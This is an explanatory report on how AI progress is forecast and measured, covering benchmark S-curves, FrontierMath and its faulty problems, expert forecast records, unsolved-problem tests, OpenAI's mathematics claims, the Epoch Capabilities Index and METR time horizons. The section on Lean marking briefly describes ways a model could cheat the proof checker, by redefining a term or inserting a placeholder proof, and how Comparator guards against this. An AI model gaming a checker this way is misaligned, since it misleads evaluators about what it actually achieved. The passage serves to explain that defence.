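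| September 2026, version 2 | 80% | 92% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The curve with a ceiling is closer to the actual scores every time. Its misses on version 2 amount to about two problems out of 41, which is small enough to be chance. A forecaster using the curve without a ceiling would have seen models fall behind the trend in spring and rise well above it in summer. Most of that apparent slowdown and acceleration came from the faulty problems and their repair.

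This success depends a lot on hindsight. Nobody knew the ceiling in January 2026, and some models probably gave the expected answer to a few faulty problems. The scores also came from tests run under different conditions.

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI acknowledged that faulty questions could make a perfect score impossible, but expected little effect on its fits because most of the scores were well below any such ceiling. This is reasonable for the middle of the curve, but much less safe for predicting when a benchmark will reach 90%, which is what readers usually want to know.

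### Fitting against compute or other benchmarks

Extrapolating benchmark scores over time works only while the causes of progress keep growing at their usual pace. If developers stopped buying chips, the forecast would still show scores rising. A forecaster who plots scores against training compute can estimate the effect of slower compute growth, but needs to know how much compute each model used.

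Epoch AI cites Owen (2024), who tested this approach in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* Owen fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models with ten times the compute. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. The combined score is easier to predict because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out.

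A model trained with 2e29 FLOP would use about 400 times the compute of Grok 4, so a forecast for 2030 has to extrapolate over two to three times as many orders of magnitude as Owen's tests did. Developers have stopped publishing the figures needed for such forecasts. Forecasters who relied on training compute alone would also have misjudged early reasoning models such as o1.

When compute figures are missing, forecasters can use a model's scores on other benchmarks instead. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences between public models on standard tests. Families of models differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. A forecaster can estimate a model's abilities from its scores on easy tests and use them to predict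 how it will do on a harder one.

Ho and colleagues do something similar with a single scale. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and the expected score is a sigmoid of α(C − D). Forecasters extend C as a straight line and then convert it into a score. This is most useful for a new benchmark, because a handful of results can establish its difficulty and years of results on older tests supply the rate of progress. If every model still scores zero, though, this method can't estimate the difficulty either.

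A single scale also hides differences between subjects. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the method of Ho and colleagues. The model scored 170 when Epoch AI counted only mathematics tests and 164 when it counted only software engineering tests, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A forecaster who relied on the general score would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra in mathematics and overestimated it in software engineering.

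When a benchmark has several record scores in the middle of its range, fitting a curve to scores over time is hard to improve on because it needs little information. Forecasting from compute is more useful for a forecast to 2030, since the supply of chips may well change the pace of progress before then. The two methods also fail in different ways, so a forecaster can learn from their disagreements.

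### What "AI in 2030" expected of mathematics

Whether the 70% forecast for Tiers 1 to 3 came true depends on the version of the test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the original problems in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the corrected ones in June. Epoch AI suspected fatal errors in roughly one third of the original problems. If models could not solve any of those, the highest possible score on the original version was about 67%, and the forecast could not have come true. In that case, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved about 75% of the sound problems, so the ability that Epoch AI had in mind arrived on time.

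Epoch AI's wider forecast for mathematics was cautious. It expected AI to assist mathematicians by 2030, for example by turning a rough proof sketch into a formal proof that a computer can check. It thought mathematicians might have to change how they work before such tools became common, and that a shortage of specialised training data could slow progress.

It did not extrapolate in areas where models had made little progress. Progress on PutnamBench, which asks for formal proofs of university competition problems, was too limited to forecast a date confidently. No systematic benchmark existed for proving substantial new theorems, and Epoch AI named "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as a task on which scaling had not yet improved performance much.

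Much of this had changed within a year. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Part of the increase may come from authors who already used AI becoming more willing to say so. Even so, AI was already in wide use as a research assistant, which Epoch AI had expected for 2030.

There is now also a systematic test of theorem proving. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%) without human help. Every success on this test is a new mathematical result.

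Epoch AI had presented its forecast as a minimum, based only on tasks where models were already improving, so early success doesn't contradict it. Early success does show a drawback of this caution, which is that the method can't predict gains in abilities that are still near zero. The more important change in mathematics between September 2025 and September 2026 was in such abilities.

### A survey that predicted 2025

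Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the record scores on several benchmarks at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 participants' predictions with the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI had just announced.

| Benchmark | Record at the start | Median forecast | Record at the end of 2025 |
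|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among participants who answered before o3's announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The starting score of 25.2% was also OpenAI's own figure. In Epoch AI's tests, which were used to resolve the question, o3 scored at most about 18.7%. In log-odds, the rise to 40.7% is about one and a half times as large from 18.7% as from 25.2%.

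Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued, sensibly, that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve and that developers were working hard on this benchmark. But all the models Epoch AI had run on it had together solved only 87% of the problems at least once, and the median forecast required one model to slightly exceed that in a single run.

Epoch AI's own analyst overestimated progress on FrontierMath. In May 2025 he expected the record to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. He later wrote that even 75% would have been a reasonable guess, because about a quarter of the problems were undergraduate level and half were graduate level, so a model that could handle graduate mathematics seemed likely to solve three quarters of them. He concluded that the tiers did not match how hard the problems were for models, and that he had read too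 much into o3's sudden jump from 2%.

The largest miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Many participants doubted that developers would publish high scores, since these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. Others thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend, which would have made their forecasts more accurate.

Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within about 77% of the ranges for FrontierMath, 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 70% for Cybench. This suggests the participants were reasonably cautious, but it is weak evidence because all the ranges for a benchmark are checked against the same result. Only 58% of the ranges for AI companies' revenue contained the true figure. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic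 and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Most of the participants followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. This didn't make them better or worse at predicting benchmarks. Those who expected that milestone sooner scored slightly lower than the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Experts and superforecasters

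The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has collected forecasts from more varied groups. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

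Superforecasters and AI specialists both underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance by then, and AI specialists about 9%. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, when language models still failed most competition problems. A curve gives little guidance when scores are near zero, and human judgement did not make up for that here.

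The institute's newer panel has a similar record on benchmarks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first results. The panel has more than 330 experts from universities, industry and policy, and 60 superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Only 23% of the experts predicted that models would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. GPT-6 Astra had saturated the benchmark's Tier 4 by September 2026.

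The experts were too pessimistic about AI, but the majority may have been right about the test they were asked about, because version 1 had so many faulty problems that no model could have come close to 100%. Benchmark scores depend partly on whether the answer key is correct, and few forecasters would have thought to check that.

The panel's forecast for programming was more clearly wrong. Its median forecast for 2026 was 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, but the best models have reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

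The experts also disagreed a great deal, which a median does not show. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from uncertainty within each expert's own answer. Even so, most forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

Forecasters who started from a mid-range score were close on FrontierMath and slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the large underestimates were on tests where models had only just begun to improve. Anyone correcting expert forecasts should therefore raise them most for the newest and hardest benchmarks, and hardly at all for those where scores are already past the halfway mark.

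### Forecasts that 2030 will settle

Epoch AI made several projections for 2030 that later tests can check. It expected models to solve existing benchmarks for writing scientific software from plain-language descriptions and for answering open-ended questions about biology lab procedures. It also reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete at a fixed success rate, measured by how long they take people, was growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, if models could handle one-hour tasks in 2025, models in 2030 would handle tasks about 390 times as long, or about ten working weeks for a person. Checking this will require much longer test tasks than researchers used in 2025.

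The expert panel's median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 18% of working hours in the United States in 2030, compared with about 4% in November 2024. Surveys of workers can test this forecast, and no model can saturate the measure or be trained on the answers. The share depends on employers' decisions as well as on what models can do, so a low figure would not prove that progress in AI had stalled. The median expert also gives a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize.

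Other forecasts are too broad to be proven wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate sharply. This range fairly describes the uncertainty, but almost any outcome would fit it.

The S-curve method can already produce a date for FrontierMath Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, which corresponds to log-odds of −3.5. If scores rose as fast as they did on the sound problems of Tier 4, the best model would reach 90% in early 2028. At half that speed it would take until mid-2029, and at a quarter until 2032. Two solved problems are too few to show which of these speeds is right, or whether 90% is possible at all. Tier 4's problems had known answers, while some of the Erdős problems may not be solvable by any method that people or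 machines find this decade.

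## Tests that use unsolved or unpublished mathematics

By September 2026 the leading models could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's problems, whose answers the problem writers already know. Testers who want harder questions can use unsolved problems, or problems whose solutions mathematicians haven't yet published. Models can't have memorised solutions to either kind. Unsolved problems are harder to mark, though, because they have no answer key.

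Three existing tests handle the marking differently:

| Test | Problems | Marking | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Unsolved, with answers a program can test | A separate program for each problem | Leaves out most of mathematics |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Unsolved | The Lean proof checker | Models must also turn their proofs into code |
| First Proof | Solved but unpublished | Two or three experts read each proof | Experts must mark every new system by hand |

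### Answers that a program can test

FrontierMath: Open Problems contains 50 problems from working mathematicians, which Epoch AI grades by how interesting a solution would be. The solution to each is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to check. The first problem was solved in March 2026, a Ramsey-type problem on hypergraphs. Ramsey problems concern how large a structure can grow before it must contain some pattern, and hypergraphs are networks whose links can join more than two points.

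Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they don't fit this format. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. Some checking programs accept strong numerical evidence instead of a proof.

Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, which would put the highest possible score between 60% and 90%. A forecaster fitting a curve to these scores would not know the maximum score, which was also true of the first version of FrontierMath because some of its problems were faulty.

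### How Lean marks a proof

In FrontierMath Erdős, each conjecture is written as a statement in Lean code, and the model must submit code that proves either the statement or its negation. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks the code. False conjectures are still fair questions because a model can earn the point by disproving them.

A model could try to cheat by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or by inserting a placeholder that Lean provisionally accepts in place of a proof. Epoch AI therefore runs every submission through Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator confirms that the statement and its definitions match the originals exactly, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. The check takes no expert time, so Epoch AI can give the same test to every new model.

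People still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original question. Contributors to a public library had already written 50 of the 68 statements. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them. In its announcement, Epoch AI acknowledged that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

Having to write Lean code also puts models at a disadvantage. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem in geometry, in an 18-page proof. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because the argument relied on a deep result that was missing from Lean's library. A model could find a correct argument of this kind and still score zero because it can't formalise the argument within the budget.

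### What the five systems solved

Bloom chose the problems from 652 that were still open on the website he runs. He included only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per problem and could work for up to 72 hours within the $300 budget. It had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

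GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved the same two every time Epoch AI repeated them, so its lead is less likely to be luck than a two-problem gap would otherwise suggest. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results across all attempts, including later ones with larger budgets and different software.

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
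|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can a set's largest number be if all its subsets have different sums? | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part is nearly two-colourable? | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers? | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
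| 571 | How fast can the largest network that avoids a given pattern grow? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction had brought that fraction down to about 22%. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be made as small as one likes. Bloom has since reworked the argument in terms that he finds more natural.

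The official score depended partly on GPT-6 Astra's prices, which OpenAI had not yet published. Epoch AI therefore metered the model's spending at a cheaper model's rates and corrected the figures afterwards. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 1 during the official run, but the result did not count because its corrected cost of $405 exceeded the spending limit. The model would have scored three with a $500 limit.

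All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. The successful attempts were cheap, and most of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 problems that GPT-6 Astra never solved. The official run gives a better estimate of how likely one attempt is to succeed. The total of five solved problems shows more of what the model can do with repeated tries, but it can't be compared with the other four models' results because those models had no extra attempts.

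The 68 problems are also not all independent. Three of them are about whether the answer to a single colouring question is 5, 6 or 7. One proof could settle all three and add more than four percentage points to a model's score, which is more than GPT-6 Astra scored in total.

By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the total, in about three months, according to the benchmark page that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom. The count includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI earlier that month. It is not a benchmark score, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much its attempts cost in total.

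Published solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models. This had not affected any model Epoch AI had tested by late October, since their latest published training cutoff was June 2026. For later models, Epoch AI plans to remove every problem solved before the model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. If it removed all 17 solved problems, the comparison would be fair, but the first five systems would all score zero on the remaining 51, so it would no longer show a difference between GPT-6 Astra and its rivals.

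### Unpublished problems marked by experts

First Proof is a project by academic mathematicians, who collect problems that arose in their colleagues' research and that the colleagues have solved but not published. *First Proof* (2026) introduced a trial batch of ten problems in February. The organisers did not control how people used AI on them. OpenAI said in *First Proof submissions* that some of its entries were the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment.

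The organisers ran the tests for the second batch themselves, under rules set out in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). A system could use only models that were publicly available by 28 May. It had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Entrants had to let the organisers publish their code, logs and answers.

*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to these rules. Google and Anthropic entered no systems, although the academic entries used some of the two companies' models. The rules also excluded any company's unreleased models, so the results cover models the public could use in mid-2026, not the best that any laboratory had.

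The organisers first tried the problems on several public models and dropped two problems that existing papers nearly answered. None of the models solved any of the final ten, so the test was probably somewhat harder for AI than a random selection of research problems.

Thirty experts then marked 39 anonymous proofs. A proof passed if it was correct or needed only small repairs. The best system, ProofCouncil, got six or seven problems right, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five. The scores are ranges because some proofs were on the borderline between small and large repairs. ProofCouncil is a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mainly uses ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but has other models check its work. It cost about $3,200 to run, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone cost $117.

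The experts also found that AI proofs often covered routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones. Several solutions to one problem followed a paper by the problem's author so closely that they reused its labels, but did not cite it. Lean would reject a proof that skipped a hard step, but it doesn't check whether a proof credits its sources.

The mathematicians who contributed the problems had recorded how long their own solutions took, but these times were a poor guide to what AI would find difficult. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time over two weeks on a geometry problem, and no AI system made substantial progress on it. Three other mathematicians needed four to five weeks for a problem about equations with random disturbances, and one AI system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

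First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch of ten new problems on 14 October. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, an academic harness, solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which uses the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none.

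The organisers had introduced negative marks for wrong answers, and Siege submitted nothing for five of the problems and correctly answered three of the five it attempted. MerLean solved one more problem than Siege, but a mathematician who has to check every proof might prefer a system that submits no answer when its confidence is low.

ProofCouncil's gain of two problems over the second batch is weak evidence of progress. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches because both the problems and the marking rules changed. Even if neither had changed, two equally good systems that each attempted ten problems would differ by at least two problems 58% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

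The organisers allowed longer human proofs with each batch, from five pages to eight and then twelve, but the best system still came close to full marks, so the test already has little room to measure further improvement. The organisers plan another batch for January 2027.

AI judges could replace the experts. In *OpenProblemBench* (2026), four AI models separately grade each solution as solving the problem fully, partly or not at all. This is much easier to repeat than a meeting of thirty experts, and it gives credit for partial progress, which a Lean check would not. But AI judges may miss gaps in the hardest steps, where First Proof's referees often found them.

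### Announcements from the laboratories

OpenAI made its largest claims outside these tests. On 8 September 2026 it published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, with a paper and a Lean proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, and OpenAI claimed to have proved that it can. The Week's *Proof* reports that 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof.

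A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found in October that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI said that its models might have found two separate proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. A Lean proof can therefore establish a result while leaving the paper's argument unverified.

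Howlett (2026) writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge say that the proof drew on their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the proof could still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

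On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which implies a success rate of roughly 9%. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), only 127 of the solved problems, or about 3% of those attempted, came with formal proofs. OpenAI did not publish the list of problems the model failed to solve.

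Outside mathematicians have checked little of this release so far, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI has already withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. The results with formal proofs are much more likely to be correct, provided the Lean statements match the original problems.

Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have proved part of another Millennium Prize Problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so other experts can't yet confirm the claim.

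SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive said GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found existing papers that Bloom did not know about. OpenAI's 2026 announcements rest on much better evidence. When the company published ten results with Lean proofs in August, Bloom called them "big news".

### Why a count of solved problems is not a trend

The number of open problems that AI solves each month is an unreliable measure of progress because it depends heavily on how many problems developers try. A model with a 3% success rate would solve about two problems if tried on 68 and about 120 if tried on 4,000. Adamczewski and Bloom recount Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Companies also often leave out the cost and how much human experts helped.

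Success rates are only partly comparable because the problems vary so much in difficulty. In work published in May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it settled nine of them, or 2.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.9% on FrontierMath Erdős. A chart of the two rates would show almost no progress, even though Bloom chose the FrontierMath Erdős problems for their difficulty and the other set included easier variants and parts of problems. The successes are also hard to count, because the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved.

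Observers also tend to choose examples after seeing the results. Bloom says many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods, while a few, including the unit distance conjecture, were famous. Listing only the famous ones exaggerates what a typical attempt achieves, and counting them all equally hides the most important advances. He selected the problems for FrontierMath Erdős in advance to avoid this.

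*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample from OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures by human mathematicians. A random sample lets testers estimate the success rate for the whole collection, including problems that nobody would have chosen to advertise. The collection also changes as people and AI systems solve the easier conjectures, so a later sample may be harder, and an improved model could still score lower.

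## Comparing the size of leaps when the tests change

FrontierMath Erdős and First Proof leave some room for better models, but GPT-4 would almost certainly score zero on both, so neither can measure how far AI has come since 2023. Older tests are too easy for recent models. Models released before GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, had already saturated most of the tests on which GPT-3 could score at all. Epoch AI gives o3's 93% on MMLU and o4-mini's 99% on HumanEval as examples.

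Researchers have tried to work around this problem by comparing gains on whichever tests were prominent at the time, linking old tests to new ones statistically, and ranking tasks by how long they take people.

### Gains on the tests of each period

When GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI asked whether the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For each step, it chose benchmarks that were widely cited at the time, especially those on which the earlier model had struggled, and subtracted the earlier model's score from the later model's. The tests for GPT-5 included science questions from GPQA, the hardest problems in MATH, and a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. Epoch AI found dramatic gains in both steps.

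It had no scores for the original GPT-4 on these three tests, so it used the earliest versions it could find, from June 2023 and April 2024. It called the resulting gains a loose lower bound, which assumes that OpenAI's updates had improved the model. The June 2023 version scores slightly below the original on Epoch AI's later capability index, which casts some doubt on that assumption, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

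The choice of tests matters more. A test usually becomes prominent while models are making progress on it, and Epoch AI favoured tests on which the earlier model had done badly. Both make a large gain likely, so a generation with much less progress might also have looked dramatic. Epoch AI acknowledged that its selection was subjective and that an objective comparison would need a far more thorough statistical analysis.

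It also warned against treating all percentage points as equal, since going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. In log-odds, the gain from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large. On MMLU, the score rose by 16.4 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 6.6 points from GPT-4 to o3. The second rise is 40% of the first in percentage points but 74% in log-odds. If 3% of the questions had faulty answers that no model could match, the log-odds figure would be about 92%.

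Epoch AI's comparison is good evidence that GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4 on the tests people cared about in 2025, but it can't show which of the two steps was larger.

### Linking tests through the models that took them

Two models can be compared without a shared test if a third model has taken both of their tests. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind use this idea in the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In their formula, the log-odds of a model's score on a benchmark equal the benchmark's steepness times the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

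Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a linking model has taken both. If both tests have a steepness of 1, the calculation is short:

- The old model scores 50% on the easy test. Its log-odds are 0, so its capability equals the easy test's difficulty.
- The linking model scores 88% on the easy test. Its log-odds are 2, so it is 2 units more capable than the old model.
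- The linking model scores 12% on the hard test. Its log-odds are −2, so the hard test's difficulty is 2 units above the linking model's capability.
- The new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. It is therefore 4 units more capable than the old model.

The result depends heavily on the linking model's scores. If that model had scored 95% on the easy test instead of 88%, the gap between the old and new models would be almost 5 units. One linking model also isn't enough to work out how steep each test is. Ho and colleagues therefore used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and kept only models that had taken at least four benchmarks. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduced all the scores at once. The method doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in capability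 it found isn't built into the calculation.

The estimates fit the scores reasonably well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors are partly systematic because models have different strengths. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding.

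Capability points have no natural zero or unit, so someone has to choose both, as with temperature scales. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its steepness to 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

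It therefore makes no sense to call a model with 160 points twice as capable as one with 80. We can still compare gaps between models, because changing the unit multiplies them all by the same number. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring gaps against the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and on their scale o1-mini was about half that jump above GPT-4. But equal gaps are only equal changes in the log-odds of success on tests, and may differ greatly in what they mean for users.

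### The index since GPT-4

GPT-4 has an ECI score of 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra has 167, a rise of 41 points, or 1.7 times the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index. GPT-4 has 126.2 in a later edition, and GPT-6 Astra has also been listed at 166. These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty in GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

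The index has risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit bends in April 2024, when the pace rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples, two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of them, depending on the criterion. Progress therefore probably sped up, but the 90% interval for the speedup is wide, from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

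Epoch AI links the speedup to reasoning models, although the first of these came out in September 2024, five months after the bend. These dates could still be compatible with that explanation, because the two fitted lines have to meet, so a sudden jump in September may appear as an earlier bend. In its later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models gained 14. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models started almost 5 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

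The line for reasoning models reaches 165.3 (90% interval 162 to 171) on 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra began to roll out. GPT-6 Astra was therefore close to the trend. Epoch AI had fitted the line to data from before the release, so this is a fair test of it.

The ECI also has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Ho and colleagues think their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests, on which most models still score close to zero. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight in the ECI.

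### Measuring models by the length of tasks

METR measures AI ability in a familiar unit, time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

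In one of the shortest tasks, the model picks out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. In a 56-minute task, it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. In one eight-hour task, it has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

Kwa and colleagues had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that nobody had been timed on. Each model then attempted every task about eight times. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

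success rate = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the sigmoid, t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly the success rate changes with length. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, but it uses human working time instead of an estimated difficulty, so the time horizon is measured in minutes.

A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would, and can't necessarily work alone for two hours. It succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons for an 80% success rate are four to six times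 shorter than those for 50%, but have grown at almost the same pace. Neither horizon measures how closely the tasks resemble real jobs.

Using METR's figures, Epoch AI calculated that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so METR had tested a replacement that OpenAI advertised as equivalent. The replacement's horizon was 9 seconds, with an interval of about 4 to 15 seconds. With that uncertainty alone, the first gain could be anywhere from 21-fold to 77-fold, so the difference between 36 and 25 is weak evidence that the second leap was smaller.

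Time horizons and capability scores largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that their scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and that each extra unit of capability corresponded to a horizon about 40 times as long. Both measures rise steadily over time and would correlate for that reason alone, so the 85% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4, and from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6

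In the original study, GPT-2 has a time horizon of 2 seconds and GPT-4 has one of 5.4 minutes (324 seconds), a leap of about 160-fold. The 2-second figure is rounded, and the more exact value in Epoch AI's table, 0.04 minutes, gives a leap of about 134-fold.

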